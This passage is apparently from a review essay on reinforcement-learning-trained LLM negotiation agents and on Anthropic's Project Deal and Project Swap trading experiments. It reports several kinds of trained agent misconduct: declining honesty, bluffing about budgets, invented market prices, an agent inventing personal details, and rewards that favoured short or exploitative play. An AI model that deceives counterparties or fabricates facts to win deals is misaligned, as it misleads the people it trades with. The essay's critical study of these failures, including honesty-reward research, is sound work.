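| Buyer $100, seller $60 | No deal, missing a $40 surplus | 0 |
| Buyer $50, seller $60 | Walks away, correctly | 0 |
| Buyer $50, seller $60 | Buys at $60 and loses $10 | 0 |

If the buyer's messages are well formed and its offers consistent, the last three outcomes all earn 1.5 points. In a group of eight runs with no gains from trade, a buyer would therefore learn nothing, whether it walked away every time or lost money every time. Models learn about closing only from cases where closing is profitable. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that this taught the 8B sellers to close deals they should have refused. The 14B sellers hardly ever did so at any stage, but with only two models, the researchers can't say whether size made the difference.

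They give the same reason for the lost surplus, that closing a deal can earn points and walking away can't, but here it is less convincing. When a deal is possible, the reward is higher for a better price and is correctly zero for a missed sale. After imitation, the 8B buyer earned about 28% of the available surplus from GPT-4.1. After reinforcement learning, it could have earned at most 20.4% even if it had closed every deal, so an algorithm that successfully maximised surplus would not have changed the buyer's strategy.

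The other parts of the reward may have favoured short negotiations. An agent that accepts an early offer has few chances to send a faulty command or contradict itself. Negotiations that exceeded the model's 16,000-token limit also scored zero, which gave shorter ones an advantage. To check this, the researchers would have to repeat the training with the surplus share as the only reward.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a Microsoft Research study by Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), shows that reinforcement learning can add to the gains from imitation. They trained Qwen3-4B on six negotiation and scheduling games, two of them about price. In the game based on Craigslist listings, the model's average score, out of 1, rose from 0.318 to 0.397 with imitation and to 0.583 when reinforcement learning followed. They used a second model to predict each negotiation's reward and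 reinforced runs that beat the prediction, rather than comparing runs within a group.

Their reward is also zero both for overpaying and for making no deal. But in both price games some price always earns points for both sides, so there is never a sensible walk-away that the reward could score wrongly. The reward includes no points for format or consistency.

Imitation was necessary in the Craigslist game because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally. The untrained buyer opened below its own target price in 3% of negotiations, and reinforcement learning alone did not improve it. Imitation raised the figure to 71%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 78%.

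### Training one side for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a simpler reward: the trained agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, in the game where both sides name a price at once. Training compared 16 negotiations at a time, all with the same price limits, and used only their ranking so that one extreme price couldn't dominate. Only the trained agent knew both sides' limits, and the two sides had four rounds to agree.

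The researchers trained a buyer against an untrained seller, and a seller against an untrained buyer. They used both GRPO and CISPO, a related method that restricts each update less tightly. The table shows prices on a scale where the seller's limit is 0 and the buyer's limit is 1, and honesty as rated by GPT-5.2 from 0 to 4. Changes are relative to the untrained model under the same information condition as in training.

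| Trained side | Method | Change in price | Change in trained side's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

For the camera, a change of 0.47 would move the price by about $19. The reward did not account for honesty, and even the untrained models in this study's other tests were usually misleading about their limits.

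The CISPO seller's average price was 1.025, slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer, which had previously kept 63% of the surplus, now lost a little on average. Under this game's midpoint rule, the price can't exceed the buyer's bid, so the buyer must have bid above its limit. The seller learned to exploit a weakness in one small model, and this might not work on stronger models, which rarely break their limits. The reward also encouraged prices above the buyer's limit because it wasn't capped at 1, so selling the camera for $110 would have earned 1.25.

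The sellers lost many sales by charging higher prices. The deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO and by 28 with CISPO. The CISPO seller raised its price more than the GRPO seller but gained less, averaging 0.18 of the surplus compared with 0.31. When neither side knew the other's limit, a condition the sellers had not trained on, both trained sellers earned less than the untrained one, even though their completed deals were at higher prices. They had learned to make high demands when they could see the buyer's limit, and apparently kept making them when they couldn't.

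Some of the fall in rated honesty may be the judge's reaction to extreme prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues write that training changed the offers more than the language. They print the first messages from a negotiation over a bag of salt, in which the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's $4.52. A jointly trained seller asked for $7.00 and wrote only that it wanted a fair price that would benefit both parties. The judge rated its honesty 0 for the whole negotiation, while an untrained seller with a similarly bland message and an offer of $5.50 got a 2.

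An agent's ratings also depend on the other agent. After GRPO training of the seller alone, the judge rated the buyer's credulity 0.46 points higher. How the researchers processed the reward affected the ratings too. When they used the actual surplus shares, the CISPO buyer's honesty rating fell by only 0.18, about half as much as with ranks, and the GRPO buyer's fell by 0.30.

### Training both sides together

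In a third set-up, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles against itself under all four information conditions, and it did not settle on an even split. When neither side knew the other's limit, the price moved towards the buyer's limit by 0.15 of the surplus with GRPO and by 0.23 with CISPO. The seller's rated honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and by 0.43 with CISPO.

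Sellers gained more because the training affected that role more. Against an untrained opponent, the jointly trained model generally shifted the price two to three times as far when it sold as when it bought. However, when only the seller knew the other side's limit, the CISPO pair's price moved slightly in the buyer's favour.

Joint training also led to fewer deals. *Welfare* is the two sides' combined gain as a fraction of the surplus. It is 1 for any deal and 0 for no deal, so average welfare equals the deal rate. The researchers report that it fell by up to 0.14. According to their detailed results, the 0.14 drop occurred when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer and neither was informed. When the trained model played both sides in that condition, the drop was 0.08.

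Training only the seller reduced welfare more. The CISPO seller's deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, which is a welfare loss of about 0.28 by the same definition. In both set-ups, the reward counts only the agent's own share, so it encourages the shading that makes trades fail under the midpoint rule.

### Penalties for losing deals

Bergemann and colleagues proposed three fixes but did not test them. The fixes were an explicit penalty for breaking the limit, more varied opponents, and a staged reward that teaches an agent to respect its limit before it learns to seek surplus. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind AgenticPay, trained a buyer with a penalty. The buyer was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and it bargained over Amazon products with an untrained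 copy of itself as the seller.

The reward for a deal is (*b* − *p*)/|*b* − *s*|, clipped to the range −1 to 1, where *b* is the buyer's limit, *s* is the seller's limit and *p* is the price. The reward is 0 if there is no deal. An offer above the buyer's limit or a badly formatted message ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

In the camera's no-gains case, the buyer's limit is $50 and the seller's is $60, so a price of $60 gives the buyer a score of (50 − 60)/10 = −1. The simulation program prevents the seller from going below its limit, so in every no-gains deal the buyer pays more than its own limit by at least the full gap and scores exactly −1. Walking away scores 0, so the buyer can learn that it is better than making a deal in these cases.

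| Buyer | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Offers above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.35% |
| Trained | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, for comparison | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.00% |

This time, reinforcement learning improved all three measures without an imitation stage, though not steadily. In the first 12 training steps, the buyer learned to open with very low bids. The seller kept refusing them, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point over the next eight steps. The buyer then raised its bids, and from about step 30 it lowered them again while still closing about 90% of deals. Offers above the limit almost disappeared within the first few steps.

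The result shows that a reward with a penalty can work, but not how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues used a larger model than Bergemann's team, trained only buyers and did not train any without the penalty. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, changing only the reward for losing deals from 0 to −1.

### Varied opponents and honesty terms

The trained buyer's 84% came from negotiations with the same model it had trained against. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, its average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41. That was still more than twice the 0.18 that a GPT-5.4 buyer earned from the same seller, although the trained buyer closed fewer deals (75% compared with 91%). Against a seller prompted to refuse almost every offer, the trained buyer's reward was 0.12. Some of the skill therefore carries over to new opponents. None of these researchers compared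 training against one opponent with training against several, so the benefit of varied opponents is still a guess.

Training carries over between similar games, but not always to different ones. Hua and colleagues found that training on Craigslist listings raised their model's score in Marketplace, another price game, from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score too, but lowered the score in a job negotiation with several terms from 0.479 to 0.371.

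Small models have a lot of room to improve in these games. In Marketplace, the untrained 4B buyer stated its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages, and its first offer averaged 96% of that limit. Training raised its Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.838, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.985 without training on the game. A model that already opens low and keeps its limit secret would probably gain much less from training.

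The third kind of repair is to reward honesty. Neither of the more successful training studies did this, and both trained buyers learned to bluff. In one negotiation published by Liu, Chen and colleagues, a buyer with a budget of $56 offers $30 for a bottle of cologne and says it can go no higher, and the seller accepts. In the Craigslist game, the share of the buyer's messages that referred to market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6% after imitation. The game provided no such prices, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the model made some of them up. A reward for honesty during reinforcement learning might come too late to prevent this habit, so the examples used for imitation would also need checking.

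Researchers have tested an honesty reward in conversation, but not in the price games described here. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure deception by how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth. In their main example, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and after each message a language model estimates what the buyer believes about its size, garage and other features. Models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward against deception showed 77.6% less deception than other instruction-tuned models.

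A bargaining agent would need a modified version of this measure. A camera buyer that never mentions its $100 limit may leave the seller with a false belief about it, but keeping the limit secret is part of the buyer's job. The reward would have to penalise false statements about the limit without penalising silence. The penalty would also have to exceed the gain from lying. If a bluff raises the buyer's share of the surplus from 0.375 to 0.5, the penalty would have to be more than 0.125.

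## Several traders at once, and agents with real people's preferences

In a simulated negotiation with one buyer, the experimenter can decide in advance what the seller gets if the talks fail. When several buyers want the same item, such as a used camera listed online, the seller's alternative is to sell to another buyer, and the value of that alternative depends on how the other negotiations are going.

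### A second buyer

Suppose the camera seller's limit is $60 and a buyer makes a final offer of $75. If nobody else is interested, the seller should accept, because it gains $15 instead of nothing.

There is now a second buyer, whose limit is equally likely to be $70 or $100. The seller can make this buyer one take-it-or-leave-it offer, but must first turn down the first buyer, who won't wait. Asking for $100 earns $40 half of the time, an expected gain of $20, while asking for $70 earns a certain $10. Turning down the first buyer is therefore worth $20, so the seller should refuse any offer from that buyer below $80, including the $75.

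If the second buyer then says it has only $70 to spend, and the seller believes it, the alternative is worth only $10. The lowest price the seller should take from the first buyer drops to $70, and $75 becomes a good offer again. In general, the lowest price the seller should take is *s* + *V*, where *s* is its reservation price and *V* is what it expects to gain from its other conversations. The experimenter can fix *s*, but *V* can change with every message and depends on how well the agent bargains with everyone else.

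If the first buyer's offer stays open, the seller can ask the second buyer for $100 and return to the $75 if the answer is no. Its expected gain is then half of $40 plus half of $15, or $27.50. The seller loses nothing by asking, unless it has a limited number of messages.

The choice of buyer also affects how much there is to divide. Selling to a buyer with a limit of $100 creates a surplus of $40, while selling to one with a limit of $70 creates only $10. A seller can make a profitable deal with the second buyer and still forgo $30 of possible surplus.

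Competition also makes surplus shares harder to interpret, because a seller with many interested buyers can look like a better bargainer than it is. If the buyer with the $100 limit pays $85, the seller's share of the $40 surplus is 62.5% by the usual formula. But if another buyer would have paid $70, the seller could have earned $10 without this buyer. The two are then dividing only the remaining $30, and the seller got half.

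### Three buyers and seven messages

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* has a language-model seller negotiate privately with three buyers, only one of whom can buy its single item. The seller may send each buyer at most three messages and only seven in total, so it can't send all three to every buyer. The buyers run on a version of the model that Liu, Chen and colleagues had already trained to buy at low prices.

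The products come from Amazon price records, and each has a public list price and a secret cost. The three buyers have budgets of 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price, in random order. All three must open with a bid of 25–30% of the list price, so the opening bids reveal almost nothing about who can pay most.

The seller's reward for a deal is (*p* − *c*)/(*L* − *c*), capped at 1, where *p* is the agreed price, *c* is the seller's cost and *L* is the list price. The reward is 0 if there is no deal, and −1 if the seller offers or accepts a price below its cost, writes to a buyer who is no longer available or breaks the message format. Because the formula uses the list price instead of the buyer's budget, it measures the seller's share of the profit available at list price, not its share of the surplus.

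One of the test products is a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. In one negotiation, the three buyers had budgets of $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. The poorest buyer couldn't cover the cost, and a sale to the middle one could have earned a reward of at most 0.44. The trained seller asked all three for the list price. Two didn't raise their bids enough, but the third raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted for a reward of 0.85. Before training, the same model wrote to only one buyer and sold the caddy for $19.00, a reward of 0.015.

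The researchers trained the seller, a Qwen3-30B-A3B model, for 72 steps. At first it named prices below its cost in about a quarter of negotiations, but it mostly stopped doing so within 12 steps. By about step 30 it was closing more deals, but still at prices near its cost, and it showed no sign that it could tell which buyer was richest. It then learned to find that buyer and to hold out for a high price at the same time.

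The trained seller was compared with 12 other sellers, including its untrained version, in 256 negotiations each. The table shows it and some of the others.

| Seller | Average reward | Deal rate | Share of list-price profit, in deals | Deals made with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.580 | 82.8% | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 68.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
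| Kimi K2.6, with reasoning | 0.077 | 63.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | −0.041 | 53.9% | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | −0.151 | 35.5% | 4.8% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.468 | 36.3% | 16.2% | 48.4% |

GPT-5.1 with high reasoning contacted an average of 2.94 of the three buyers, more than the trained seller's 2.47, but usually didn't sell to the richest one. DeepSeek-V3.1 made 61.6% of its deals with the middle buyer. These models seem to have accepted the first bid that comfortably covered their costs, although another buyer could have paid far more.

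However, the trained seller had an advantage because one buyer could always afford the full list price, both in training and in this test. A seller could therefore keep asking for that price without ruling out a sale.

### Higher prices or more sales

A second test removed that guarantee. The seller had nine messages for five buyers, whose budgets ranged from 40% to 115% of the list price. The buyers chose their own opening bids and ran on three versions of the trained buyer instead of one.

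| Seller | Average reward | Deal rate | Share of list-price profit, in deals | Deals made with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.540 | 70.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.400 | 95.1% | 42.1% | 46.5% |
| Kimi K2.6, with reasoning | 0.300 | 96.0% | 31.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.241 | 91.8% | 26.2% | 69.1% |

The trained seller still earned the most, but its lead shrank and it closed far fewer deals than the other three. The richest buyer had become easier to find, because that buyer made the highest opening bid 63.7% of the time. GPT-5.1 without reasoning wrote to only 1.11 buyers on average and found the richest almost as often as the trained seller, so the trained seller's advantage over it must have come mainly from charging higher prices.

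Under the researchers' reward, a missed sale earns nothing and any sale above cost earns something, yet they call the trained seller's lower deal rate "strategic selectivity". Kimi K2.6 closed 96.0% of its negotiations, so a profitable sale was nearly always possible. The trained seller's higher prices more than made up for its lost sales, but it would have earned more by holding out just as long and then taking the best remaining bid. With these budgets, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five buyers can afford the list price. Training never included such a market, which may be why the seller held out too long.

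Across the 12 comparison sellers, deal rate and profit share are positively correlated in both tests, at about 0.6 and 0.5, because the weakest models tend to do badly on both. These results don't show the general trade-off that the researchers also describe among untrained models, in which those that close more deals earn less on each. That trade-off applies only to sellers that can hold out for a good price.

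### Several products at once

*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to a seller with several similar products. Each buyer wants at most one and has a different private limit for each product. The seller knows its own cost for every product but has to work out the buyers' limits from their bids and messages. Once a buyer and the seller agree, that buyer and that product leave the market. The total number of messages is again too small for the seller to have a full conversation with every buyer.

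A deal can now look good and still be a mistake, because it uses up both a buyer and a product. Suppose a seller has two cameras that cost it $40 each:

| | Limit for camera A | Limit for camera B |
|---|---|---|
| First buyer | $100 | $90 |
| Second buyer | $95 | $50 |

Selling camera A to the first buyer creates a surplus of $60, the largest of any single sale. Selling camera B to the second buyer then adds $10, for a total of $70. Selling B to the first buyer and A to the second creates $50 + $55 = $105. The seller has to pass up the largest single surplus to get the higher total, and it can discover this only by asking the first buyer about camera B before closing the sale of camera A.

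Liu and colleagues built the game from about 6,500 marketplace products and trained the seller on its profit across the whole catalogue. The reward didn't include matching, but the seller's matches improved as its profits did. The trained seller equalled or beat models with around a trillion parameters on both profit and match quality. The improvement also carried over to markets of other sizes, unfamiliar price ranges and buyers whose limits for different products were correlated.

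### Why more traders can mean higher scores

In AgenticPay, scores rose as the number of traders increased. Competition does not seem to explain this. The global score rewards an even split, so a second buyer should lower it by driving the price up in the seller's favour.

A simpler explanation is that extra traders give an agent more chances to find someone it can agree with. The small models' failure rates are a rough test of this. Qwen3-14B failed to close a deal in 30.8% of the 13 tasks with one buyer, one seller and one product, but in only 19.4% of the other 98. Given its average score when it closed a deal, that difference alone would raise its global score by nearly 10 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the failure rates were 53.8% and 48.0%.

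This is only weak evidence for the explanation. If Qwen3-14B had failed the simple tasks at the same rate as the others, it would have failed two or three of the 13 instead of four. The three large models closed a deal in every task, so extra traders can't have raised their scores by preventing failures. Any rise must have come from more even prices, faster agreements or differences between the products. A proper test would keep the product and the first buyer's limit the same and add a second buyer to half of the runs.

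### Project Deal

In all of these simulations, the experimenter assigns the values, but an agent that represents a real person has to learn what that person wants. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic based the agents' prompts on interviews with employees and let the agents trade the employees' own belongings.

Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents met in a Slack channel, where a program prompted them in random order to list an item, bid on one or close a deal. The employees they represented could not step in or approve a purchase. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them, and each received a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

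Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel and carried out the trades from only one run. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Anthropic could therefore compare prices for the same item under different models without knowing what the item was worth to anyone.

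For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the median price was $12. Employees bought and sold an average of about 2.7 items each in the real run, so at those rates a weaker agent would have cost a typical participant around $14. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents.

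Competition between buyers can raise the price, as it did for a lab-grown ruby. An Opus seller asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. When a Haiku seller offered the same ruby for $40, a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

The gap was probably smaller than the raw averages suggest. Opus sellers received $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. The item-by-item comparison attributes only $2.45 to the buyer's model, so much of the difference may reflect which items each group bought.

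Participants didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's. The group was too small to settle the matter, since at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for a statistically significant result. A weak agent would be even harder to spot in an ordinary market, where people would see only one outcome, whereas these participants could compare all four side by side.

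### Did the instructions matter?

Some employees asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one. One wanted the agent to speak like a cowboy down on his luck, which it did throughout. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay significantly less either.

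Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of the instructions. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more (p = 0.778), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. That range includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus. The employees also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways, as the asking prices suggest.

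The result is harder to reconcile with Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, in which warm and dominant prompts led to clearly different outcomes. The tournament's agents used the older GPT-4o-mini, and its participants wrote whole prompts, while most of the prompt text in *Project Deal* came from a shared interview process. A brief request for toughness may affect the outcome less than a complete strategy does.

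### Learning a person's taste

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up experiment, separated how well an agent understands its owner from how well it trades. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read. Their agents then traded with one another on an open floor to get each person a book they would enjoy.

The participants also ranked ten books by how much each one interested them. The organisers could use these rankings to judge how well each agent represented its person, which they could not do with the prices in *Project Deal*. For any two of the books, the agent and the person preferred the same one 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

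Anthropic considers agreement on 61% of pairs surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is a poor guide to what an agent should trade for. If a person's liking for the books and the agent's estimates of it jointly follow a bell curve, this agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. Even an agent that always got the book it ranked first out of ten would then give its person, on average, only about 34% of the improvement over a random book that their true favourite would bring.

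This helps explain the experiment's main finding, that the agents traded well and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Better negotiating can't help much if an agent is trying to get a book that the person it represents doesn't want.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. These reruns test the effect of instructions better than *Project Deal* does, because the organisers varied the instructions deliberately instead of relying on what each employee had happened to request. The model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. However, most of the shortfall came from missing information, so a longer or better interview might help people more than a stronger trader would.

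### What assigned values leave out

An assigned limit of $100 is exact, and the agent knows it from the start. A real buyer may not know their own limit, or may give a misleading one in an interview. Suppose a buyer would really pay $100 for the camera but tells the agent $80, and the seller's limit is $85. The agent walks away, and a scoring program that uses the stated limit counts this as a correct refusal in a no-gains case, although the buyer has missed a deal with a surplus of $15.

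The amount a person will pay for an item can also depend on what they already own. One agent in *Project Deal* bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. The agent had judged the owner's taste almost perfectly, but a second snowboard was presumably worth much less to the owner than the first. To represent this, a utility function has to account for the person's other possessions instead of giving each item a fixed value.

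Some of the employees' wishes had little to do with price. One wanted colleagues to see them as nice rather than as a haggler, so a lower price could have made the result worse for them. Another employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and a colleague's agent accepted after a long discussion that included invented details about moving house. The outing went ahead. A formula based on price would score the deal as zero for the dog's owner, or as a loss if she had set a minimum price.

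Assigned values still let the experimenter calculate the surplus and detect every violation. One could combine the two approaches by assigning a person a limit, backing it with money as Vernon Smith proposed, and letting the agent learn it only through an interview. The experimenter could then measure how much the person lost because the agent misunderstood the limit and how much because it bargained badly.
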